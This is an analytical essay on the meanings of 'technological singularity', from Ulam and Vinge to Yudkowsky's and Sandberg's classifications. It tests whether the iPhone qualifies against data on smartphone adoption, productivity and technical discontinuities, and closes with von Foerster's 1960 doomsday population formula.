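# What counts as a technological singularity, and how it differs from ordinary radical change such as the iPhone

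## Where the term comes from and what it has been used to mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technology, and in most versions artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast or so far that human life afterwards bears little resemblance to human life before. Writers don't agree on a more specific meaning. They have used the term for growth that becomes infinite, a limit on what anyone can foresee, machines that design better machines, and the arrival of minds superior to human ones. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, people have used the term inconsistently, and researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) no longer use it much.

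The term is still widely used outside that circle. Newitz (2008), in *This ain't the singularity*, denied that the iPhone was one. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who helped found that company and now competes with it, each declared that we are already in the singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted both men but reported no definition from either, and supplied its own, the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported the same remark of Altman's and took the word to mean AI that surpasses humans. A machine could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other, so we can't judge Newitz's claim or Altman's until we settle which definition applies.

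### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam published the memoir, *John von Neumann*, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in May 1958. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

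That is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought, because Ulam was paraphrasing him after his death. In a December 1957 letter to Robert Oppenheimer (Institute for Advanced Study archives, 1957), Ulam said he had written the first draft in haste and had not yet corrected it, though he expected to have time for changes. Later writers have been less careful than Ulam. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Danaylov (2012) presents the words as von Neumann's own and adds a second definition that he calls "alleged".

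The British statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into the discussion; Ulam's sentence does not mention them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated to 1965), he argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and did not speak of a singularity.

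Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the two ideas together. In the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, which Danaylov quotes, he wrote that the creation of intelligences greater than our own would bring history to a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard statement and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Later writers credit Vinge with coining the term, but he gave a new sense to a word that Ulam had used in print a quarter of a century earlier.

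The metaphor has two sources. Vinge took his from physics, while *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. Here the function is the rate of progress. The choice of source affects what people expect, since a black hole suggests a future that nobody can see into and a graph suggests a curve that goes vertical.

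The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass audience in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. His definition, as Danaylov reprints it, is a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with so deep an impact, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Vinge, by contrast, had described an event. Kurzweil's definition doesn't include infinity or a superhuman mind, although he does forecast human-level AI in about 2029 and a merger of humans and computers in about 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The definition doesn't specify how rapid or deep the change must be, so a loose reading could include many products.

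### Three classifications

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained that people were mashing distinct ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated these ideas into three schools, each with a core claim.

The first school, Accelerating Change, holds that technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the future will bring more of it than people expect when they judge by what they have lived through. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. The growth is typically exponential, meaning that it continues at a constant percentage rate, like money left at fixed interest. Exponential growth can be slow or fast. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year needs almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, while one that doubles every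 two years needs twenty. It never reaches infinity at either rate. Some writers take the singularity to be nothing more than this kind of growth. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, a hostile essay in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes it as exponential technological growth carried to its logical conclusion. Newitz, in her column about the same special issue, instead took the word to mean a change that people from the past could not comprehend.

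Vinge advocates the second of Yudkowsky's schools, the Event Horizon. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the present and be stranger than most science fiction. Good and Yudkowsky himself advocate the third school, the Intelligence Explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that can make smarter minds creates a feedback loop, because those minds can then work on making still smarter ones.

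These core claims support one another, but each school also has a strong claim, and the strong claims conflict. The strong claim of Accelerating Change is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date new inventions in advance. The strong claim of Event Horizon is that nobody can predict anything after smarter-than-human minds appear, and that of Intelligence Explosion is that progress leaves the old curve altogether. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law (the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years) past the arrival of such minds is therefore relying on the first school and contradicting the other two. Writers still mix the schools together. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, attributes to Kurzweil the idea of a sharp break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict, although Yudkowsky treats Kurzweil as the forecaster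 by smooth curves.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 1997, in a passage that Danaylov reprints, as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every area, from original scientific work to good judgement and dealing with others. He left open whether it runs on a computer, a network of computers or living tissue.

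*An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, lists nine meanings found in the literature. Sandberg observes that many writers, including Vinge, combine several of them, and that the three major groupings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. These are the same as Yudkowsky's schools. Yudkowsky's scheme leaves out the other ideas on the list or folds them in.

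The third classification instead looks for what the accounts have in common. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. They require any account of it to include acceleration, which is a rising rate of growth in some quantity such as computing power per dollar or economic output, and discontinuity, which is a break or turning point in human history. Thorstad lists the quantity as a separate third requirement, which is an improvement because a claim of acceleration means little until one knows what is accelerating. He chooses the general intelligence of artificial agents. In 2016, on the *Singularity Hypotheses* blog, Eden added superintelligence to the two original common characteristics. This narrows the field a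 good deal, because a transformation without any artificial mind could still qualify under the 2012 version.

The table compares the three schemes. The one-line meanings paraphrase Sandberg, but the entries in the last three columns are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Sandberg's definition | What a singularity is | Nearest of Yudkowsky's schools | Acceleration? | Discontinuity? |
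|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Accelerating Change | Yes | Not by itself |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of still better technology | Accelerating Change | Yes | Not by itself |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Intelligence Explosion | Yes | Yes, once machines leave people behind |
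| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | Intelligence Explosion (its outcome) | Not required | Yes |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Event Horizon | Only in some versions | Yes |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when artificial minds succeed humanity | None | Not required | Yes |
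| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | None | Yes | Yes |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and this is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow | None | Only until that moment | Doubtful, since the curve stays smooth |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time | None | Yes | Yes |

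Fewer than half of these definitions clearly have both features that Eden and colleagues require. The definition in the last row, infinite progress, has done the most harm to the term's reputation. Sandberg writes that few people, if any, find it plausible, but because of the word "singularity", critics assume that every version depends on a mathematical infinity and dismiss them all as unphysical.

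Sandberg's "linear takeover" model shows that the nine meanings do not all describe the same event. In the model, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If people score 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 5 points every year, the machines draw level after eighteen years and reach double the human score twenty years after that. By then a superintelligence may well exist, so definition D holds. Definition A does not, because the yearly gain never grew, and in percentage terms it shrank from 50 percent in the first year to 5 percent at parity. Onlookers would probably report an explosion anyway. Sandberg suggests that people judge differences in intelligence finely near their own level and coarsely far below it, and on that assumption a steady climb looks like a long period of nothing followed by a leap. Vinge's glut of technical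 riches is the opposite case, in which progress accelerates but no superhuman mind arrives.

### Definitions, tests and the strength of evidence

A definition states what a singularity is, and a test is an observation that would count for or against one having occurred, under a stated definition. Influenza, for example, is an infection with a particular virus, and a fever is one of the signs by which a doctor suspects it. People fairly often confuse definitions with tests when they discuss singularities, and treat an impressive machine or a startling year as a singularity rather than as possible evidence of one.

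A definition can also be clear and still give us nothing to argue about. Yudkowsky made this complaint about the inflexion point (row H above). If the singularity is merely the time when technology develops fastest, he asked, what makes that time interesting apart from its definition, and what follows from it? A claim worth testing has consequences we could look for, and Sandberg (2011) names some in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*. Feedback loops with increasing returns, in which each gain makes the next larger or easier, might be a sign of an emerging type A singularity. Progress towards AI or brain emulation might also be evidence, since he expects extremely rapid growth once mental capacity becomes cheap to copy.

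How much an observation counts for depends on a number called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the observation if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the observation if the claim is false)

Invented figures can illustrate the fever example. If 80 of every 100 patients with influenza have a fever, and 10 of every 100 patients who are ill for some other reason do, the likelihood ratio of a fever is 80 ÷ 10, or 8. If 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 100 of them have influenza, the doctor will see 80 fevers among those 100 and 90 among the other 900. A patient with a fever therefore has influenza with probability 80 in 170, or about 47 percent, up from 10 percent before anyone took a temperature. But if 70 in 100 patients are tired whichever illness they have, the likelihood ratio of tiredness is 1, and the probability that a tired patient has influenza stays at 10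 percent. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence for a claim, even if we would expect to see it if the claim were true.

The starting probability also matters. If only one patient in a thousand had influenza, the same fever would raise the probability to less than 1 percent. Thorstad relies on this point when he argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, meaning that a claim that starts with a low probability needs strong evidence before it deserves much belief. He applies this to the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. Someone who starts with a higher probability can be persuaded by weaker evidence, and a fair part of the disagreement over the singularity is about what the starting probability should be.

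The same observation can also have a different likelihood ratio for each claim it is used to test. In the straight-line example, a machine that overtakes the best human experts in every field would be overwhelming evidence for a singularity in sense D. Whether it was also evidence for one in sense A would depend on how fast the machine had reached that level.

The same question applies to the iPhone. Ordinary progress occasionally produces an enormously popular device, and a world on the verge of a singularity presumably would too. So in nearly all of the nine senses, the phone's popularity has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and any better evidence would have to come from what the phone changed.

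## What the iPhone changed

Apple put the first iPhone on sale in the United States in June 2007. It combined a mobile phone, a music player and a web browser in a device with a glass touchscreen, when most phones had a keypad. BlackBerry and Nokia had already been selling smartphones for years. The statistics below cover smartphones of every make, most of which run Google's Android system rather than Apple's. They overstate the iPhone's own effect, because some of the change would have happened without Apple.

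### How smartphones spread

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in May 2011, when the centre first asked, and 91 percent do now. Three quarters of adults already had a cellphone in late 2007, so most people who bought a smartphone were replacing a cellphone.

Ownership followed an S-shaped curve. The usual formula for one is the logistic curve:

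share of owners = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which ownership reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the pace. The formula implies that the percentage growth rate at any moment is k × (1 − share ÷ L). When hardly anyone owns the product, the bracket is close to 1, so ownership grows exponentially at a rate of about k. At half the ceiling, the percentage rate has halved, but the curve is at its steepest, meaning that more people are buying the product each month than at any other time. Growth approaches zero as ownership nears the ceiling.

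The table compares some of Pew's readings with two calculated curves. The exponential curve continues the growth rate from May 2011 to May 2013, about 27 percent a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 92 percent and passes through the readings for May 2011 and November 2016, which makes k about 0.39.

| Survey | Owners found by Pew (% of US adults) | Exponential curve (%) | Logistic curve (%) |
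|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| May 2013 | 56 | 56 | 53 |
| July 2015 | 68 | 93 | 69 |
| November 2016 | 77 | 127 | 77 |
| February 2019 | 81 | 216 | 85 |
| February 2021 | 85 | 348 | 89 |
| June 2026 | 91 | 1,230 | 92 |

The logistic curve reaches its halfway point, 46 percent, in August 2012, and Pew's surveys found 44 percent that August and 45 percent in September. The curve fits less well later, because the last buyers came more slowly than it predicts. Pew also moved from telephone interviews to web and mail in 2023, which may account for part of the rise after 2021. But the 92 percent ceiling is known only in hindsight. In May 2013 the two curves were three percentage points apart, and nobody with only those two years of data could have told which one ownership was following.

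Sandberg's inflexion-point definition, applied to this curve alone, puts the singularity in American smartphone ownership in August 2012. I doubt anyone noticed it at the time, which lends some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that nothing follows from the definition.

The levelling off does not show that the smartphone was unimportant, though. The share of people who own a product can't pass 100 percent, so ownership of any product, even a superintelligent assistant, has to level off. The shape of the curve, like the phone's popularity, is therefore almost no evidence either way.

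Smartphone adoption is at an earlier stage worldwide than in the United States. TelecomLead's *Mobile Internet Adoption Surges in 2024, But 3.1 bn People Remain Offline* reports that 4.4 billion people, or 54 percent of the population, were online through a smartphone in 2024, according to GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. Newsbeast's *Mobile internet*, which covers GSMA's next report, puts the number at 4.6 billion, or 56 percent, by the end of 2025. The world gained 250 million such users in 2024 and 200 million in 2025, so growth slowed from about 6 percent a year to about 4.5. Adoption may level off well below the American rate unless phones get cheaper. Among people who know of the mobile internet, the main obstacles are the cost of devices and a lack of literacy and digital skills, according to Newsbeast. More than nine in ten of those who don't use the mobile internet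 already live within range of a network. In low-income economies, only 53 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, according to *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

### What people would accept to give it up

The smartphone changed where people use the internet and, for many, whether they use it at all. Mobile connections make up 84 percent of the world's broadband connections, Newsbeast reports. In the United States, Pew Research Center finds that 16 percent of adults own a smartphone but have no home broadband, rising to 29 percent in households with incomes under $30,000. People now carry a map that shows where they are, send messages without paying for each one, and pay in shops with their phones. Not all of this began with the smartphone. The Kenyan operator Safaricom launched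 M-Pesa, which lets people send money by phone, in March 2007, three months before the iPhone went on sale, and it ran on the cheapest handsets.

Many of these services are free, which makes their value hard to measure. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people pay. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni, 2018) argues that consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond its price, would in principle be a better measure of changes in well-being. For a free service, consumer surplus is the whole value, and one way to measure it is to ask people how much money they would need to go without the service.

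In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published the results of such experiments (MIT Sloan, 2019). Each participant chose between keeping a service and giving it up for a set period in return for a set sum. The researchers varied the sum from person to person to see how the share who accepted rose with the offer. The median value is the sum at which half accept. In the Facebook experiment, the researchers told participants that they would carry out the choice of one person in 200, and they paid only if that person stayed off the site. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016, and about $38 in 2017.

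The choices about whole categories of services were hypothetical, and the sums were much larger. In 2017 the median American participant wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and $155 for instant messaging. But students in a Dutch laboratory wanted a median of about €536 to give up the messaging service WhatsApp for a single month. Almost everyone in the Netherlands arranged their lives on WhatsApp, while Americans could fall back on ordinary text messages. The experiments measure how hard a service would be to replace in a place where everyone else still has it.

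The amounts are large enough to show that users value digital services highly, but they are weaker evidence of what the iPhone changed. Many people already used search and email on desktop computers before 2007, and a participant who gives up search for a year loses it on every device. Maps come closest to a service that the phone transformed, because people find them most useful when they are out.

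### The productivity slowdown

If the smartphone had sped up economic progress, we would expect labour productivity, or output per hour worked, to have grown faster. In the United States, its growth instead slowed from 2.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, according to Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the faster rate and in 54 years at the slower one. The slowdown began before the iPhone went on sale, so the smartphone did not cause it, but it continued after the phone arrived.

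Some economists suspect that the statistics are missing the gains. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, gave photography as an example. People took about 80 billion photos in 2000 and about 1.6 trillion in 2015, while the cost per photo fell from around 50 cents to almost nothing. GDP included the collapse in sales of film and cameras but not the value of the extra photos. A phone that replaces a camera, a satellite navigation unit, an alarm clock and maps can make a household better off while reducing measured output.

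Official statistics surely miss some of the gains from digital technology. The dispute is about whether those gains are large enough to account for the productivity slowdown, and Syverson gave four reasons to doubt it. First, he calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, the American economy would have produced at least $2.7 trillion more in 2015, or about $8,400 per person. The largest estimate he could find of the surplus from internet-linked technology was less than a third of that. Second, productivity also slowed in dozens of other countries. If uncounted digital gains were the explanation, the slowdown should have been bigger in countries that made or used more information technology, but it wasn't. Third, for the explanation to hold, the industries that produce digital goods and services would have had to grow several times as fast as the statistics show.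 Fourth, if companies were paying workers to make things that they then gave away, national income would exceed measured output. It has since 2004, but that gap opened before the slowdown began, and it came from unusually high profits, not wages.

David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They agreed that official price indexes understate how fast computer hardware improves, but found that this error hid more growth from 1995 to 2004, when the United States made more of its own hardware, than it did later. Correcting it makes the measured slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger. They also pointed out that many of a smartphone's benefits fall outside the market. Someone who finds a restaurant faster with a phone makes better use of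 an evening, which is a real gain, but it does not mean that businesses produce more per hour of work.

I don't think the choice experiments, which came out after both papers, overturn Syverson's argument that the surplus is too small to make up for the missing output, even though the median value of search alone is about twice his $8,400. The slowdown is about growth, so to fill the gap, the uncounted surplus must have *risen* by thousands of dollars per person after 2004, and by more than the uncounted surplus from earlier inventions rose before then. GDP has never included the consumer surplus from clean water or electric light, which people would also want a great deal of money to live without. We also can't add the categories together, because someone who has already lost email would probably pay more to keep messaging. *GDP-B* (2019), by Brynjolfsson, Collis, Eggers and two colleagues,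 proposes a broader measure of output and estimates that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. The slowdown was 1.5 points, so even the higher figure fills only about 7 percent of it. Filling the rest would take more than a dozen services as valuable as Facebook, all new since 2004.

A better defence of the smartphone is that major technologies take a long time to show up in productivity figures. Paul David (1990) observed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories did not get the full benefit of electricity until the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. If the smartphone follows a similar timetable, the figures for 2015, eight years after the iPhone's release, are too early to settle its eventual effect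 on productivity. They are still fairly strong evidence that the iPhone had not set off a rapid acceleration by then.

### Whether it broke a technical trend

A device can be a leap in engineering without changing the economy. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, offers a way to measure such leaps. It defines a discontinuity as progress far above what the earlier trend predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

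The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had at least one jump of 10 years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in trends generally.

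Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden jump in technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power, which AI Impacts counts as around 7,000 years of progress. Even a large jump can depend on which quantity one measures. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

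A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, and Grace judged that the jump from Eli Whitney's cotton gin was not robust. Sempere (2020) rates the telephone "Probably not" a discontinuity, but gives radio a yes, in *Added techprior database*, a collection of his own judgements on the histories of dozens of technologies.

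AI Impacts studied telecommunications, though not smartphones. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in how much information people could send and how far between 1840 and 2015, or in the total capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018. Both periods include the launch of the iPhone. The phone's own specifications were ordinary or worse, so there was no discontinuity on those measures. Nokia's N95, on sale a few months earlier, had a five-megapixel camera, GPS and a fast 3G connection. The first iPhone had a two-megapixel camera, no GPS and a slower connection, and its owners could not install other companies' apps until Apple opened its App Store in July 2008.

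The iPhone's improvements were harder to measure. A person could read an ordinary web page on it and work it with a finger, and a trend in the usability of pocket computers might well show a jump at 2007. There are two reasons not to make much of such a jump. First, jumps are common in narrow measures. Grace reports that the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Second, ten years of progress at once is a demanding threshold in a field that already moves quickly. If a quantity doubles every two years, ten years of progress means a 32-fold improvement. A product three times better than its rivals, as the iPhone may have been, would be only about three years ahead of the trend, which is well short of a discontinuity.

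Grace also noticed that a lasting change in the pace of progress often matters more than the jump itself. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. With printing, for example, the jump in the number of books was no bigger than others in nearby centuries, but afterwards the number doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. A lasting change in growth would therefore be better evidence than a jump that the smartphone was a turning point. The telecommunications series show no obvious change of this kind, and American productivity growth slowed.

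### A general-purpose technology or an application of one

Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for an invention that reshapes an economy without necessarily breaking any trend. In *General purpose technologies 'Engines of growth'?*, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995) described such a technology as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Electricity is the standard example, since it gave factories a better source of power and made the refrigerator, the radio and the computer possible.

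The smartphone clearly has the first feature. It has improved a good deal since 2007, although nobody can yet say whether it will keep improving for as long as electric motors did. It has also led to other inventions, such as ride-hailing, which requires both driver and passenger to carry a connected device that can determine its location.

The objection is that the phone borrowed most of this from elsewhere. Its processor came from the computer industry, its content from the internet and its positioning from satellites. In 2008 Newitz called the iPhone a new interface on yesterday's innovations, and treated the internet as the new thing. But being built from earlier inventions can't be enough to disqualify it. In *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar (2005) list 24 general-purpose technologies from the domestication of plants onwards, including both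 the motor vehicle and the internal combustion engine inside it.

If we had computers and the internet but no smartphones, a bank or an engineering firm in a rich country would operate much as it does now, with its staff at their desks. We would lose ride-hailing and much of social media, and hundreds of millions of people in poorer countries would have no internet access. That is a large loss, but most of it is the loss of the internet in places that no other device had reached. I would therefore count the smartphone as the form in which two general-purpose technologies, the computer and the internet, reached most of humanity, and not as a third. Even if it had its own place on the list of general-purpose technologies, that would not make it a singularity, since the list also includes lean production, which nobody considers one.

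## A singularity as growth without limit in a finite time

Unlike smartphone ownership, which levels off, a singularity in the mathematical sense is growth that gets ever steeper and reaches infinity on a particular date. This is the "infinite progress" definition, the last on Sandberg's list, and one famous forecast based on it put the date at 13 November 2026.

### How a quantity can reach infinity

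Let x be the size of something that grows, such as a population, an economy or a stock of knowledge. A simple rule for its growth is

dx/dt = k × x^(1+a)

Here dx/dt is the amount that x gains per year, k sets the pace, and a measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k × x^a. If a is 0, the rate is k at every size, and growth is exponential. If a is above 0, the rate rises as x rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

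To find the size at a later time t, we integrate the rule from a starting size x₀. For any a above 0 the result is

x(t) = 1 ÷ (x₀^(−a) − a × k × t)^(1/a)

The expression in brackets shrinks as time passes and reaches zero when t = 1 ÷ (a × k × x₀^a). On that date the formula divides by zero, and x is infinite.

The quantity x can double infinitely many times in a finite time because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Take x₀ = 1, k = 0.03 and a = 1, so x starts out growing at 3 percent a year. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and all the doublings together take 33.3 years. At a steady 3 percent, every doubling takes 23 years, so infinitely many would take forever. A smaller positive a delays the infinity but doesn't remove it. With the same 3 percent start, x becomes infinite in year 333 if a = 0.1 and in year 3,333 if a = 0.01.

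The table compares the case a = 1 with steady exponential growth at 3 percent.

| Year | Hyperbolic size | Hyperbolic growth rate (% a year) | Exponential size | Hyperbolic ÷ exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 3.5 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 4.3 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 7.5 | 1.82 | 1.37 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 30 | 2.46 | 4.07 |
| 33 | 100 | 300 | 2.69 | 37 |
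| 33.3 (one third of the way through year 34) | infinite | infinite | 2.72 | infinite |

After five years the hyperbolic quantity is only about 1 percent larger than the exponential one. If our measurements are off by 7 percent, which is good for historical statistics, the gap between the curves does not exceed the error until year 11, a third of the way to the point where the hyperbolic quantity becomes infinite. Until then the measured sizes fit both curves almost equally well, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The growth rate is a better guide, because on the hyperbolic curve it has risen by more than 40 percent by year 10, but a run of good years can raise a growth rate too. By year 30 the curves are easy to tell apart, but only about three years are left before that point.

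### The doomsday formula

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied this kind of growth to the world's population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve, and fruit flies in milk bottles roughly follow this curve. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans are different because they communicate. People can work together against natural threats, so a larger population may make itself safer and better fed, and its growth rate may rise with its numbers.

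They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for the curve of this type that came closest to them. It was

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. This is the formula of the worked example in another form, with a very close to 1. The percentage growth rate is 99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. The paper also claimed that the end date could have been worked out long before. Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted it to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

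The predicted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the formula could not give an exact day. Von Foerster chose Friday the 13th of November because it was his birthday, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026). The paper told readers not to worry about famine, because their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" instead.

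Demographers wrote to *Science* calling the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the authors defended their mathematics in reply. For a while, population growth supported their formula. The next table compares the formula's values with United Nations population estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula (% a year) |
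|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4 |

As late as 1987, *Science* published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, who lists it among the follow-ups to the original paper. In an October 2026 retrospective in *Science*, quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall writes that hyperbolic growth outperformed the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low.

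Accounts differ about when the formula failed. SciTechDaily says the population began to fall behind it around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. Sandberg, writing about hyperbolic fits in general, says population stopped following the curve in about 1970. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the number of people from the growth rate. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year and then fell, whereas the formula required 2 percent by 1977 and more every year after that. But the population had started out ahead of the curve, so the curve took almost two more decades to overtake it. Anyone who checked only the headcount in 1987 would have thought the forecast was doing well, even though growth had stopped keeping up with the formula ten years earlier.

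### Which assumption failed

The formula needs the growth rate to keep rising with population. For that to happen, more people must produce better technology, which must in turn produce more people. Michael Kremer's 1993 growth model, which Sandberg describes, explicitly assumes both. Technology improves at a rate proportional to population, because a larger population contains more inventors. Output per person stays at the bare minimum needed to live, so the population grows until it has used up every gain. Together these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the case a = 1. Kremer found that this matched most of history reasonably well.

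The second link broke because, although technology kept improving after the 1960s, people used the gains to live better and had fewer children. News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* reports the demographer Dalkhat Ediev's explanation that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, above all among children. Once most children survive, lower death rates can add little more growth, and any further acceleration has to come from more births per woman, which biology limits.

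A rough calculation shows how soon the formula would have reached that limit. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population. For the population to grow by 14.4 percent in 2020, as the formula required, the average woman in that group would have had to give birth about every 21 months, even if nobody died. From the start of 2023 she would have needed to have more than one baby a year, so the growth the formula described became physically impossible nearly four years before the date when it gives an infinite population. In practice, birth rates began to fall long before biology would have forced them to, and SciTechDaily puts the global birth rate today at slightly less than half its 1960 level.

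Von Foerster and his students had asked for roughly that. Their paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control like a thermostat that would hold the population steady. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half, and they discussed heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Birth rates have fallen in most countries without such taxes.

Von Foerster probably did not expect the population to become infinite. Time (1960) reported soon after publication that he did not really believe it would. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that he meant it tongue-in-cheek, to show that a fixed formula is hopeless for a system that adapts and that humanity should act before finite resources forced it to. Rocha complains that Birchenall missed the joke. The subtitle of von Foerster's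 paper supports the milder reading, since it makes the infinity conditional on the population growing as it had in the last two millennia. That would also explain why von Foerster and his coauthors could defend their mathematics in earnest while giving the date for effect.

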